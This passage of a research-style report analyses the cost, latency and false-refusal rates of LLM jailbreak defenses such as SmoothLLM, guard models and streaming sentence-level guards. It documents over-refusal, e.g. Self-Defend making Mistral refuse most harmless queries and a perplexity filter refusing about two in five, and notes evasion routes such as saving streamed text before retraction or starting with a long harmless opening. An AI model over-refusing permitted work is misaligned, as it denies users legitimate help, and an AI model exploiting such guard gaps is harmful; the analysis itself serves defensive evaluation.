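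SmoothLLM adds the same percentage to the cost however long the answer is, because every copy of the prompt gets a full answer. Checks that only read add a smaller percentage as the answer gets longer, because reading an answer is cheaper than writing it. With a 3,000-token answer, the undefended request costs $0.064. Self-examination then adds 25 percent instead of 52, and a guard model adds 1.25 percent instead of 2.6. Self-examination nearly doubles the cost of classifying a long document with a one-word answer, because almost all of the original work was reading, and the check repeats it.

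Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers usually charge for it as output. If the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before the 300-token answer, the undefended request costs $0.07 and nine more runs add $0.63. A guard that reads only the prompt and the visible answer still costs $0.00026, which is now less than half a percent of the cost of the undefended request.

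A guard that reasons before giving its verdict costs more to run. If the small guard writes 500 tokens of reasoning, at one twentieth of the served model's output price, its cost roughly triples to $0.00076. If the served model checks itself with 500 tokens of reasoning, the check costs $0.015, more than answering the original request without reasoning. This is one reason to keep reasoning checks for a minority of cases, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner.

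A detector of fixed size accounts for a smaller share of the total computation as the model it protects grows. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, using models that accept both images and text. Their defense scores each request with a separate detector. It lets low-scoring requests through, adds examples of safe behavior to the prompt for those in the middle, and may refuse high-scoring ones.

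| Served model | Without defense | With defense | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.74 s | 0.87 s | 0.13 s | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.96 s | 1.11 s | 0.15 s | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.34 s | 1.52 s | 0.18 s | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2.86 s | 3.13 s | 0.27 s | 9.4% |

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues explain the falling percentage by the detector's nearly constant computation. That can't fully explain the figures, because the added time doubles from the smallest model to the largest. If it had stayed at 0.13 seconds, the overhead on the largest model would have been 4.5 percent. The rest of the added time probably comes from the added examples, which the served model has to read.

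The figures also measure time rather than computation, and the largest model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The point still holds for ordinary models, as the earlier example of a 4-billion-parameter guard showed, so a percentage from an academic test on a small open model can greatly overstate what the same guard would add to a large commercial service.

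This doesn't rescue SmoothLLM or self-examination. Their extra work runs on the served model, so their cost grows along with it.

### Defenses built in by training

A developer can avoid most of the extra computation per request by changing the model's parameters. Circuit breaking, a training method from 2024, trains the model to divert the internal signals that lead to harmful answers, so that its output breaks down before it completes a harmful request. Running the trained model takes no more computation than running the original.

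Some trained-in defenses do add computation. A model trained with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, may write extra reasoning tokens on every request. In the priced example, 100 such tokens would add $0.002, or 20 percent, to the cost of the request.

Robey and colleagues dismissed defenses that require retraining as computationally infeasible for large models. That objection was reasonable for one kind of training, in which the developer computes new attacks as the model changes. Generating 1,000 attack strings with GCG would take 256 million queries, and much of that work would have to be repeated during training. Methods that don't need new attacks avoid this computation.

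The training itself can take little computation. It requires about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as a forward pass, because the developer also has to compute how to change each parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a hypothetical set of 10 million tokens would therefore take roughly 4.2 million trillion operations. The same model would use as much computation to answer about 23,000 ordinary requests.

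Testing the result may take more computation than the training. Suppose the developer runs a new GCG attack for each of 100 harmful requests, with 256,000 queries per attack and 60 tokens per query. That uses as much computation as nearly 1.2 million ordinary requests, or about fifty times as much as the training run. The developer also has to check that the model still answers harmless questions and hasn't become worse at other tasks, and people have to spend time looking for jailbreaks that automated attacks miss.

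Together, the training and the GCG tests use about as much computation as 1.2 million requests. This adds 1.2 percent to the computation of a service that handles 100 million requests before it replaces the model, and 120 percent to that of a service that handles a million. SmoothLLM with ten copies would add the same amount after about 130,000 requests, so training adds less computation for any service of moderate size.

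A developer that trains a defense into a model has to repeat the training and testing for each release, and for each size of model it sells, because the defense is specific to one set of parameters. A separate guard model can often stay in place when the developer replaces the model it protects, although the developer should test the combination again.

Customers who rent a model usually can't retrain it or add a probe. Robey and colleagues gave this as a reason for designing a defense that only needs to send prompts and read answers. Outside researchers could test such a method on commercial models in 2023 without help from the companies. But this design meant that all the added computation had to be done for each request. A developer with access to the model's parameters and internal signals has options that require less computation, and so has less reason to adopt a defense designed for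 people without that access.

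## Delay and streamed answers

In the priced example, a guard model that checks the finished answer adds only 2.6 percent to the cost of a request. But it can delay the first word the user sees by several seconds, because the check can't start until the answer is complete.

SmoothLLM's vote and self-examination also have to wait for finished answers. The service must either hold the answer back until the check ends or show text that the check may later find harmful (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't React*).

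The variant of SmoothLLM that answers the original prompt after the vote partly avoids this delay, because the service can stream the final answer. If the response to each copy of the prompt stops after 20 tokens, the vote takes about a quarter of a second at 80 tokens a second, plus the time to process the copies.

### Withholding text or retracting it

When a service withholds an answer until a guard has checked all of it, the user waits mainly for the model to write it. At 80 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 3.75 seconds to write and a 3,000-token answer takes 37.5 seconds. A small guard may add only a few hundredths of a second, so a faster guard would hardly shorten the wait.

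If the service shows text immediately, it may have to retract some of that text later. A chat application can remove an answer from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. When a company uses the model through an API, the text is already in that company's software, where the service cannot delete it. Retraction can still help a user who came across harmful text by accident, but it does little against someone attempting a jailbreak, who can use a short script to save whatever arrives before the stop.

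Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's API has used classifiers that can stop an answer partway through, and its example of a stopped response still contains the text written up to that point. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to reset the conversation before continuing, for instance by removing or rephrasing the refused turn. OpenAI likewise warns that customers whose data it has agreed not to retain can receive an error in the middle of a streamed answer.

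OpenAI also withholds text, but only from some users. According to *Safety checks*, its guide for developers, OpenAI may delay streaming while it runs additional checks if a user appears to be violating its policies. If the request fails those checks, no text appears. OpenAI recommends showing a loading spinner during the wait. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an OpenAI page for users, says that some requests in those two fields can also take longer than usual. An earlier version of that page said that OpenAI might temporarily check every request, whatever the subject, from an account that was using GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra and had recently made many risky requests.

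If a service holds back 1 percent of its answers until they are complete, and each takes two seconds to write, the average time to first token rises by only about 20 milliseconds, but the users in that 1 percent wait the full two seconds. A biologist whose ordinary work keeps triggering the checks may wait that long every time.

### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

A service can also check the answer in pieces. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with 4 billion parameters that judges an answer sentence by sentence. The service holds each sentence in a buffer and releases it once the guard has approved the answer up to and including that sentence. The "sentences" are short because the software also splits the text at commas.

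Yu and colleagues compare three schedules. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, v the number of tokens the model writes per second, M the number of chunks, and D the time for one check. The total time is then

check once at the end: N ÷ v + D

pause after every chunk: N ÷ v + M × D

check each chunk during the writing of the next: N ÷ v + (M − 1) × Δ + D

where Δ = the larger of 0 and D − N ÷ (M × v)

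Δ is how long a check keeps running after the next chunk has been written. If the guard finishes before then, Δ is zero and the check adds nothing to the total. No chunk follows the last one, so its check always adds the full D.

The average answer in the test data had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. Checking once at the end adds 36 milliseconds, while pausing to check after every chunk adds 576 milliseconds. The overlapping schedule adds only 36 milliseconds at every tested speed from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because even at 160 the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens, which is longer than the average check.

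Checking at the end and overlapping the checks look equally good when measured by the time to the last token, but a reader cares more about the time to the first. The formulas and averages give the following times at 80 tokens a second, counted from when the model starts writing.

| Schedule | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12.5 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Once at the end | 2,036 ms | 2,036 ms |
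| Pause after every chunk | 161 ms | 2,576 ms |
| Overlapping checks | 161 ms | 2,036 ms |

With the overlapping schedule, the first text appears almost 1.9 seconds earlier than with the check at the end. Even the pausing schedule, which takes the longest to finish, would seem faster to most readers than an answer withheld until the final check. It delivers about 62 tokens a second, roughly ten times reading speed. In code completion, the programmer waits for the last token, so the pauses matter more and the check at the end is as good as overlapping.

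The gap grows with the length of the answer. At the same speed, a service that checks only at the end shows nothing for the 20 seconds it takes to write a 1,600-token answer. With overlapping checks, the first text still appears after 161 milliseconds.

At these averages, the model writes chunks faster than the guard can check them above about 278 tokens a second, so the checks no longer fully overlap with the writing. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds to write, which is 4.75 milliseconds less than the guard needs to check it. Yu and colleagues report a total added delay of 102.5 milliseconds at that speed. Their formula gives 15 × 4.75 + 36 = 107.25 milliseconds, while the published figure matches 14 overlaps instead of 15. The difference is too small to affect their conclusion.

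A bigger limitation is that these times come from replaying finished answers at fixed speeds, not from running a busy service. Suppose a service is writing 1,000 answers at once, each at 80 tokens a second. It completes 8,000 chunks a second, and at 36 milliseconds per check, about 288 checks are in progress at any moment. The guard would have to process them in batches, and any queue would lengthen each check. Some slowdown is tolerable, because a check can take up to 125 milliseconds before it delays the chunks behind it.

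Averages also hide how much chunks vary in length. A two-token chunk such as "However," takes 25 milliseconds to write at 80 tokens a second, which is less time than a check takes. A long list without punctuation would count as a single chunk, so the user would have to wait for all of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their splitter has no special rules for abbreviations, decimal numbers, web addresses or code.

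Repeated checks also need more computation than a single one. If the guard rereads the whole answer each time, it reads 10 tokens at the first check, 20 at the second and 160 at the last. That adds up to 1,360 tokens, 8.5 times the length of the answer, plus 16 readings of the user's prompt, though caching removes most of this work.

Stopping harmful answers early saves too little to make up for this. On five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged harmful answers after reading between 5 and 27 percent of their tokens, which saved the served model 64 to 451 tokens per answer on average. In the earlier example of 100 jailbreak attempts among 100,000 requests, saving 451 tokens on every attempt would total about 45,000 tokens. If the average answer has 300 tokens, the service writes 30 million, so the saving is 0.15 percent.

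### Keeping up with the model

Some guards check every token instead of every sentence. The best known is Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025. It processes each token as the served model generates it and keeps its earlier results, so it never rereads the answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares it with a guard from the same family that judges complete texts and had to reread the growing answer every 32 tokens. Processing time rose almost in proportion to the answer's length for the streaming guard and much faster for the other.

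Kavumba and colleagues propose a simple test of whether such a guard is fast enough. They divide the guard's time per decision, r, by the served model's time per token, g:

ρ = r ÷ g

If ρ is below one, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token is ready, and the service can stop the answer in time. If ρ is above one, extra tokens reach the user after the one that should have triggered the stop. The estimated number of extra tokens is ρ rounded up, minus one.

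StreamGuard's developers timed seven versions of the guard on Nvidia H100 processors. Each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters needed 9.8 milliseconds per token on the same hardware, so the largest guard, also with 8 billion parameters, passed the test with a ratio of decision time to token time of 0.969. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which needed 99.2 milliseconds per token, the same guard's ratio was 0.096.

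A score of 0.969 leaves a margin of 0.3 milliseconds, and the times are averages, so some decisions will probably arrive late. The larger model's wide margin may also be fragile, because that model was writing only ten tokens a second. If an operator sped it up tenfold without speeding up the guard, the score would return to about 0.96. Kavumba and colleagues used standard research software and expect that specialized serving software would speed up both models, but the score improves only if the guard speeds up by a larger factor than the model it protects.

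The estimate of extra tokens is too low for a guard that fails the test and checks every token in turn. If SentGuard had to check each token from a model writing 80 tokens a second, it would score 2.88 (36 ms ÷ 12.5 ms), which suggests two extra tokens. But because each check takes longer than writing a token, the backlog would grow throughout the answer. The model would write 160 tokens in 2 seconds, and the guard would need 5.76 seconds to check them. Checking chunks of ten tokens lowers the score to 0.29, so SentGuard keeps up easily.

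A guard can also pass the test and still let users see harmful text. The ratio measures how soon a verdict takes effect once the guard has enough text to reach it. Even a fast guard may need a whole sentence to recognize that an answer has turned harmful, and the user will already have seen that sentence unless the service buffers the text.

### Judging an unfinished answer

A complete answer gives a guard more evidence than its first half. A model may explain that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, and then offer instructions to anyone determined to do it anyway. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) use an answer like this in *From Judgment to Interference* to show how a harmless opening can precede the harm. Conversely, an opening that sounds alarming may lead to a refusal, a safety warning or a scene in a novel.

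Running an ordinary guard on unfinished text can greatly increase false alarms. Li and colleagues trained a classifier with 7 billion parameters on complete answers, then had it judge the growing text after every new token. It wrongly flagged 36.8 percent of harmless answers in this streaming test, compared with 6.7 percent when it read them whole. It also caught more of the harmful answers, 98.4 percent instead of 92.3, because it flagged more answers overall.

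Yu and colleagues found the same problem with published guards. Their StreamSafe benchmark includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. When it read everything at once, the version of Qwen3Guard for complete texts scored 95.3 out of 100 on F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms. When it judged the answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45 percent of the harmless ones at some point. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 91.8 on complete texts and flagged 59 percent of the harmless ones in the streaming test.

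Training a monitor on unfinished text solves much of this problem. Li and colleagues built a monitor of the same size that learned from labels on individual words as well as on whole answers. It passed 97.7 percent of harmless answers and caught 97.2 percent of harmful ones. They tested it on the same dataset they used to train it, so it may do worse on other text, but the comparison monitor that wasn't trained on unfinished text had the same advantage.

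The main difficulty is labeling the beginning of an answer that later becomes harmful. Qwen's researchers look for the first token at which the text is unsafe. They have several models continue the answer from each point and check whether at least 85 percent of the continuations are unsafe or borderline. They then use another model to judge whether the text so far is unsafe on its own. They label the first token that meets both tests, and everything after it, as unsafe.

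Kavumba and colleagues train their guard to predict harm instead. They also generate continuations, 16 for each point in their main setup, but they label each point with the average harmfulness of its continuations. An opening that promises instructions for a bomb gets a high score even though it contains no instructions yet. This lets the guard act before the harmful text appears, but it may also stop an answer that would have turned out harmless.

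### Many checks, many chances of error

Even an accurate guard can produce many false alarms if it checks each answer many times. One mistaken flag is enough to stop a harmless answer, and the user is left with a fragment. If each check wrongly flags a harmless text with probability f, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in K checks is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^K

If a guard wrongly flags harmless text in 1 percent of its checks, and its errors are independent, it will stop 14.9 percent of harmless answers when it checks each answer 16 times. A guard that checks 160 tokens one by one stops almost the same share, 14.8 percent, with an error rate of only 0.1 percent per check. To stop only 1 percent of harmless answers over 16 checks, a guard needs an error rate of about 0.06 percent per check.

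Real checks are not independent, because each one covers all the earlier text plus a little more. A phrase that causes an error at one check will probably cause another at the next. When errors cluster in the same answers, the actual rate is lower than the formula gives, but it can't be lower than the error rate of the worst single check. These two figures give a rough range.

Yu and colleagues measured the actual rate by counting a harmless answer as a false positive if SentGuard flagged it at any point. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, applies the same rule. SentGuard's false-positive rate averaged 7.41 percent over five benchmarks. If the 16 checks of an average answer were independent, the error rate would be 0.48 percent per check, and a harmless answer ten times as long would trigger a false alarm 54 percent of the time.

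Longer answers go through more checks, but SentGuard's results suggest that length affects false positives less than this would imply. Judging by the tokens SentGuard saved, harmful answers averaged about 470 tokens on the WildGuardTest benchmark and about 110 on Safe-RLHF. Yet its false positive rate was 4.5 percent on WildGuardTest and 15.2 percent on Safe-RLHF. This isn't a clean test, because the harmless answers may differ in length from the harmful ones and the benchmarks define harm differently. But the subject of an answer and the way a benchmark labels it seem to matter at least as much as the number of checks.

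An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flag before stopping an answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream stops an answer only after two tokens in a row are flagged as unsafe. If each harmless token had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, a single-flag rule would stop 80 percent of harmless 160-token answers, while the two-in-a-row rule would stop about 1.6 percent. The actual improvement is probably much smaller, because wrong flags tend to occur on neighboring tokens.

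A monitor that waits for more harmful tokens before stopping an answer also misses more harmful answers. When Li and colleagues raised the number of harmful tokens their monitor had to find, the share of harmful answers it caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent, while the share of stops that were justified rose from about 84 to 98 percent. They suggest a low number for children's services and a higher one for customer support.

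### How early the guards catch harm

SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of harmful answers within their first two sentences, or around 20 tokens. Yu and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. They built one of the five benchmarks, StreamSafe, together with SentGuard's training data, so the table also gives the averages without it.

| Measure | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
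|---|---|---|
| Harm flagged within two sentences, all five benchmarks | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| Streaming false positive rate, all five | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| Harm flagged within two sentences, without StreamSafe | 90.7% | 77.8% |
| Streaming false positive rate, without StreamSafe | 8.1% | 8.5% |

SentGuard still flags harm earlier on the four outside benchmarks, but its lead shrinks from 21 to 13 percentage points, and the two guards have nearly equal false positive rates. Both rates would be too high for ordinary traffic, since Cunningham and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 0.38 percent limiting. But the benchmarks consist largely of answers on sensitive subjects, and a guard should make fewer mistakes on everyday subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets.

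Judging single tokens reduces accuracy somewhat. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that its streaming guard scored about two F1 points lower on average than its guard for complete texts. In about 86 percent of 813 harmful test answers, the streaming guard's first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 answers and counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. Their 8-billion-parameter guard flagged 92.6 percent of the answers on time and missed 4.9 percent entirely. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9 percent on time and missed 7.9 percent. On a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, the two guards had false positive rates of 4.5 and 4.6 percent, respectively.

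That balance depends on how cautious the developer makes the guard. When Kavumba and colleagues trained the guard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it flagged 95.1 percent of the harmful answers on time, but its false positive rate rose to 6.8 percent.

In 91 percent of these harmful answers, the harm began in the first sentence, so the test contains few that start with a long harmless passage. An attacker who knew about the guard might try to produce such answers.

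### Reasoning, tool calls and speech

A service that hides the model's reasoning gives the guard extra time. At 80 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning take 37.5 seconds to generate. The guard can check them as they appear without delaying the answer. If it finds a plan to give harmful help, the service can stop before showing the user any of the answer.

Reasoning is harder to judge than a finished answer because it is informal and often includes ideas that the model later rejects. On 569 samples that included reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens about 67 percent of the time. This delay matters less if the reasoning is hidden from users, provided the guard detects the harm before the answer begins. SentGuard did better on StreamSafe, flagging 89.8 percent of harmful samples within two sentences and 99.8 percent within six, but StreamSafe is the benchmark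 closest to SentGuard's training data.

When a model uses a tool, for example to send an email or run a program, the check has to finish before the tool runs because the action can't be retracted. This doesn't conflict with streaming, since the software can't act until it has the complete instruction, but the check's whole running time is added to the task. At 36 milliseconds per check, 50 tool calls would add 1.8 seconds. Yu and colleagues did not test SentGuard on tool calls, and they recommend separate permission checks for them.

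There is less evidence on voice. Yu and colleagues tested only text and expect audio to need new methods, since harmful speech may unfold without clear sentence boundaries. If a service writes the answer as text before converting it to speech, a text guard can check each sentence before the user hears it. The user would hear silence while waiting for the first sentence. After that, there would be plenty of time to check each sentence, because speaking one takes several seconds and the model writes one in less than a second.

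## False refusals and worse answers

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, most flags were mistakes because attacks were rare. Mistakes make up an even larger share of flags when attacks are rarer. In another invented example, a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious requests, and the service refuses everything the detector flags. The service then stops 950 malicious requests a day, and the number of legitimate requests it refuses depends on the detector's false positive rate.

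| False positive rate | Harmless requests refused per day | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% | 380,000 | 0.25% |
| 1.83% | 1.83 million | 0.05% |

The two lowest rates are assumptions. The 0.38 percent is the refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers considered limiting, and the 1.83 percent comes from a test of Llama Guard on a mix of ordinary and deliberately misleading prompts.

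At a false refusal rate of 0.05 percent, the service refuses about 53 harmless requests for each attack it stops. At 1.83 percent, it refuses more than 1,900. A developer might accept 53 false refusals to stop one attack that seeks help with a biological weapon, but not to stop one that seeks an insult.

Catching more attacks would barely change these figures. A perfect catch rate would add 50 correct refusals a day, while lowering the false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.04 percent would prevent 10,000 false refusals. The frequency of attacks matters much more. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, as in the earlier example, about 66 percent of refusals would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.05 percent.

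False refusals cluster around certain subjects, so they affect some users more than others. If they were spread evenly, someone who sent ten requests a day would get one every 200 days at a rate of 0.05 percent, and every five or six days at 1.83 percent. If all 50,000 false refusals at the lower rate fell on the 1 percent of traffic that concerns sensitive work, the service would refuse 5 percent of those requests, and a specialist sending ten of them a day would get a false refusal every other day.

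### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OR-Bench* that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few false refusals, because models mostly make this mistake on requests close to the boundary with harmful ones. Benchmark designers therefore write prompts near that boundary.

XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts written by hand to resemble harmful ones. One asks about Harry Potter's criminal history, and another asks what suicide is. XSTest also includes harmful prompts, to detect models that avoid false refusals by answering everything. By 2024 the harmless prompts had become too easy for the best models, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters answered nearly all of them.

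OR-Bench is a larger and harder set of 80,000 prompts, which Cui and colleagues generated automatically. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. It then rewrote each request as five prompts that sounded risky but had a harmless purpose. One asks for legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered. Three other models voted on each prompt, and Cui and colleagues kept those that a majority judged safe. A rejected prompt could still qualify if the voters judged another model's answer to it safe.

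Cui and colleagues also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. A high refusal rate on this subset partly reflects how they chose it. They recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

Neither benchmark's refusal rate can substitute for the rate on ordinary traffic. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20 percent of borderline prompts and 0.02 percent of all other harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is borderline, its false positive rate across all traffic is about 0.04 percent, one five-hundredth of its rate on a benchmark of borderline prompts. The benchmarks are still useful for comparing two detectors, or the same model with and without a defense.

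Some prompts in OR-Bench may also deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues found that their voters passed 16 percent of harmful prompts and 96 percent of harmless ones. If a tenth of the candidate prompts were harmful, about 1.8 percent of those that passed would be harmful.

An error of that size matters for a detector that flags very few prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and two other detectors in a system that checks users' prompts while they are encrypted. The verdicts matched those on unencrypted text 99.7 percent of the time. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 11 of 805 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, or 1.37 percent. It also flagged 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, or 2.20 percent, but by Cui's estimate up to 18 of those 1,000 might really be harmful, so some of the 22 flags may have been correct.

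The 1.83 percent in the table above combines both sets and would change with their proportions, so it doesn't predict how often Llama Guard would flag ordinary traffic. The AlpacaEval figure is a closer guide, but with only 11 errors, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.4 percent. To show with the same confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.05 percent, a researcher would need to test about 6,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms.

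The two other detectors made only one and three mistakes on the same 1,805 prompts, but they gave almost no protection. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate was 11.0 percent without a detector, 11.0 percent with one of these two, 10.8 percent with the other, and 7.1 percent with Llama Guard. A low false positive rate is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how many attacks the detector stops.

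### Eleven defenses on six open models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, applying eleven defenses to six open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To count false refusals, they used XSTest's harmless prompts and harmless queries that users had written for Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o mini sorted the replies into full answers, partial refusals and full refusals, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand.

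They measured the accuracy of three of the models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; on health, law and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam; and on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions.

Five of the defenses are familiar from earlier sections: the perplexity filter, Llama Guard, self-examination, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM. The others work as follows:

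- Self-Reminder adds an instruction to answer responsibly.
- Goal prioritization tells the model to put safety before helpfulness.
- In-context defense adds an example of a harmful request and a refusal.
- Retokenization breaks words into unusual tokens.
- Intention Analysis has the model work out what the user wants before it answers.
- Self-Defend has the model examine the request for harm first.

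The table shows the results for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. "Refused" means a full refusal, and the token counts are averages per Open Assistant query.

| Defense | Harmful XSTest prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Open Assistant queries refused | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% | 41 | 436 |
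| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% | 53 | 480 |
| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 55% | 622 | 435 |
| Self-examination | 25.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 55% | 507 | 487 |
| Self-Reminder | 27.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 54% | 89 | 328 |
| In-context defense | 35.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 54% | 88 | 306 |
| Goal prioritization | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% | 850 | 340 |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% | 390 | 352 |
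| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% | 161 | 468 |
| Paraphrasing | 31.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 32% | 334 | 637 |
| Retokenization | 25.5% | 12.9% | 29.0% | 32% | 86 | 323 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 44% | 242 | 2,627 |

Self-Defend let Mistral answer only 1 percent of the harmful prompts, but it also made the model refuse 80.8 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts and more than two thirds of ordinary queries. With the same defense, Llama 3.1 refused 17.2 percent of the XSTest prompts and 4.4 percent of ordinary queries. A developer therefore can't rely on a false refusal rate measured on a different model.

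Intention Analysis cut Llama's accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 0.81 to 0.62, and Mistral's from 0.55 to almost zero. Refusals probably don't explain Mistral's result, because it refused only 2.8 percent of ordinary queries with this defense. Mistral may have described the user's intention without solving the problem, or given answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize, and neither failure would be counted as a refusal.

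Shorter answers may be another sign of lower quality. With the in-context defense, Mistral wrote 30 percent fewer tokens per answer, although full refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Shorter answers can be better, so the drop doesn't prove that the answers got worse, but it would give a developer reason to read some of them.

The amount of computation a defense added did not predict how often it falsely refused queries. Self-Defend increased the number of tokens Mistral wrote by only 7 percent but refused most ordinary queries. SmoothLLM increased the number of tokens written sixfold and caused few extra refusals, though it reduced accuracy on GSM8K.

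Some of the results look doubtful. With Llama Guard, Llama's accuracy fell from 53 to 15 percent on health questions and from 31 to 9 percent on law questions, while its math results hardly changed. Llama Guard checks answers without rewriting them, so to cause the drop in health accuracy it would have had to block about 72 percent of the correct answers. Yet it raised Llama's full refusals of ordinary queries only from 1.6 to 2.8 percent. Llama Guard may be very sensitive to medical and legal subjects, but a scoring error is also possible.

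The partial refusals are even harder to interpret, and only the full refusals can be compared across models. For Phi with retokenization, the paper reports full refusals of 40.2 percent of ordinary queries and partial refusals of 70.9 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so the partial figure must include the full refusals. For Mistral with Self-Defend, the partial figure is lower than the full one, so it can't include them.

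The comparison also measures the defenses' drawbacks better than their benefits. Its harmful prompts were plainly worded questions from XSTest, without any jailbreak technique. The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM are meant mainly to stop strings of gibberish, which these prompts didn't contain.

### Why the perplexity filter refused so much

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the six models fully refused between 42.9 and 44.9 percent of Open Assistant queries with the perplexity filter, compared with 1.6 to 2.8 percent without a defense. Few people would keep using an assistant that refused more than two in five ordinary questions. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' view that simple rules such as this filter are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants.

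The recommendation is based on accuracy and the resources needed to run the filter. The filter left accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro unchanged in all three models tested. Blocking two fifths of those questions would have lowered accuracy sharply, so nearly all of them must have passed. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues say rule-based checks are the most prone to false refusals, but they don't reconcile this with their recommendation.

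The choice of threshold could explain much of the problem. For a prompt of n tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ n) × sum of ln p)

where p is the probability that the scoring model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. One very unlikely token has a large effect on a short prompt. Suppose a typing error produces a token with a probability of one in a billion. In a five-token prompt the perplexity rises from 50 to about 1,440, but in a 100-token prompt it rises only to about 59. A strict threshold can therefore block a short question with a spelling mistake and pass a long, tidy examination question.

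Zhang and colleagues don't state the threshold they used, but their filter seems to have blocked much the same queries whichever model it protected. It raised full refusals by between 41.3 and 42.1 percentage points on all six models, as one would expect from a single scoring model with a fixed threshold. The percentages fit a sample of about 254 queries, although the paper mentions 1,000. Even with the smaller sample, an increase this large and consistent can't be due to chance.

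Other researchers set the threshold in ways that limit false alarms:

- *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Text no stranger than those requests passes, and the researchers then check the filter on normal instructions from AlpacaEval.
- *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) starts from an acceptable false positive rate on harmless emails and sets the threshold to match. It warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can all have naturally high perplexity.
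- Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, use a fixed threshold of 1,000, with Llama 2 as the scoring model. Their filter caused no additional false refusals on any of seven models.

The prompts may also have contributed. Mai and colleagues used questions such as how to kill a mosquito, while Open Assistant's queries come from real users, who may mistype words or paste in code. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, models with the filter refused between 11.6 and 20.4 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. The filter caused fewer refusals on XSTest than on Open Assistant, although XSTest's prompts sound far more dangerous. This suggests that the filter was reacting to unusual text rather than sensitive subjects.

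The most likely explanation is that the threshold is too low for ordinary queries. Running several thresholds on the same queries would test this. But raising the threshold also has a drawback. The filter that caused no false refusals for Mai and colleagues also did not reduce the success of any of their attacks, because those attacks used readable text.

### Worse answers on larger models

Mai and colleagues tested six other defenses. Their seven models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They measured accuracy with ten multiple-choice questions from each of 57 academic subjects, and false refusals with 500 prompts that resemble harmful requests. Half of these prompts are labeled "harmless" and half "controversial", so some refusals may be defensible.

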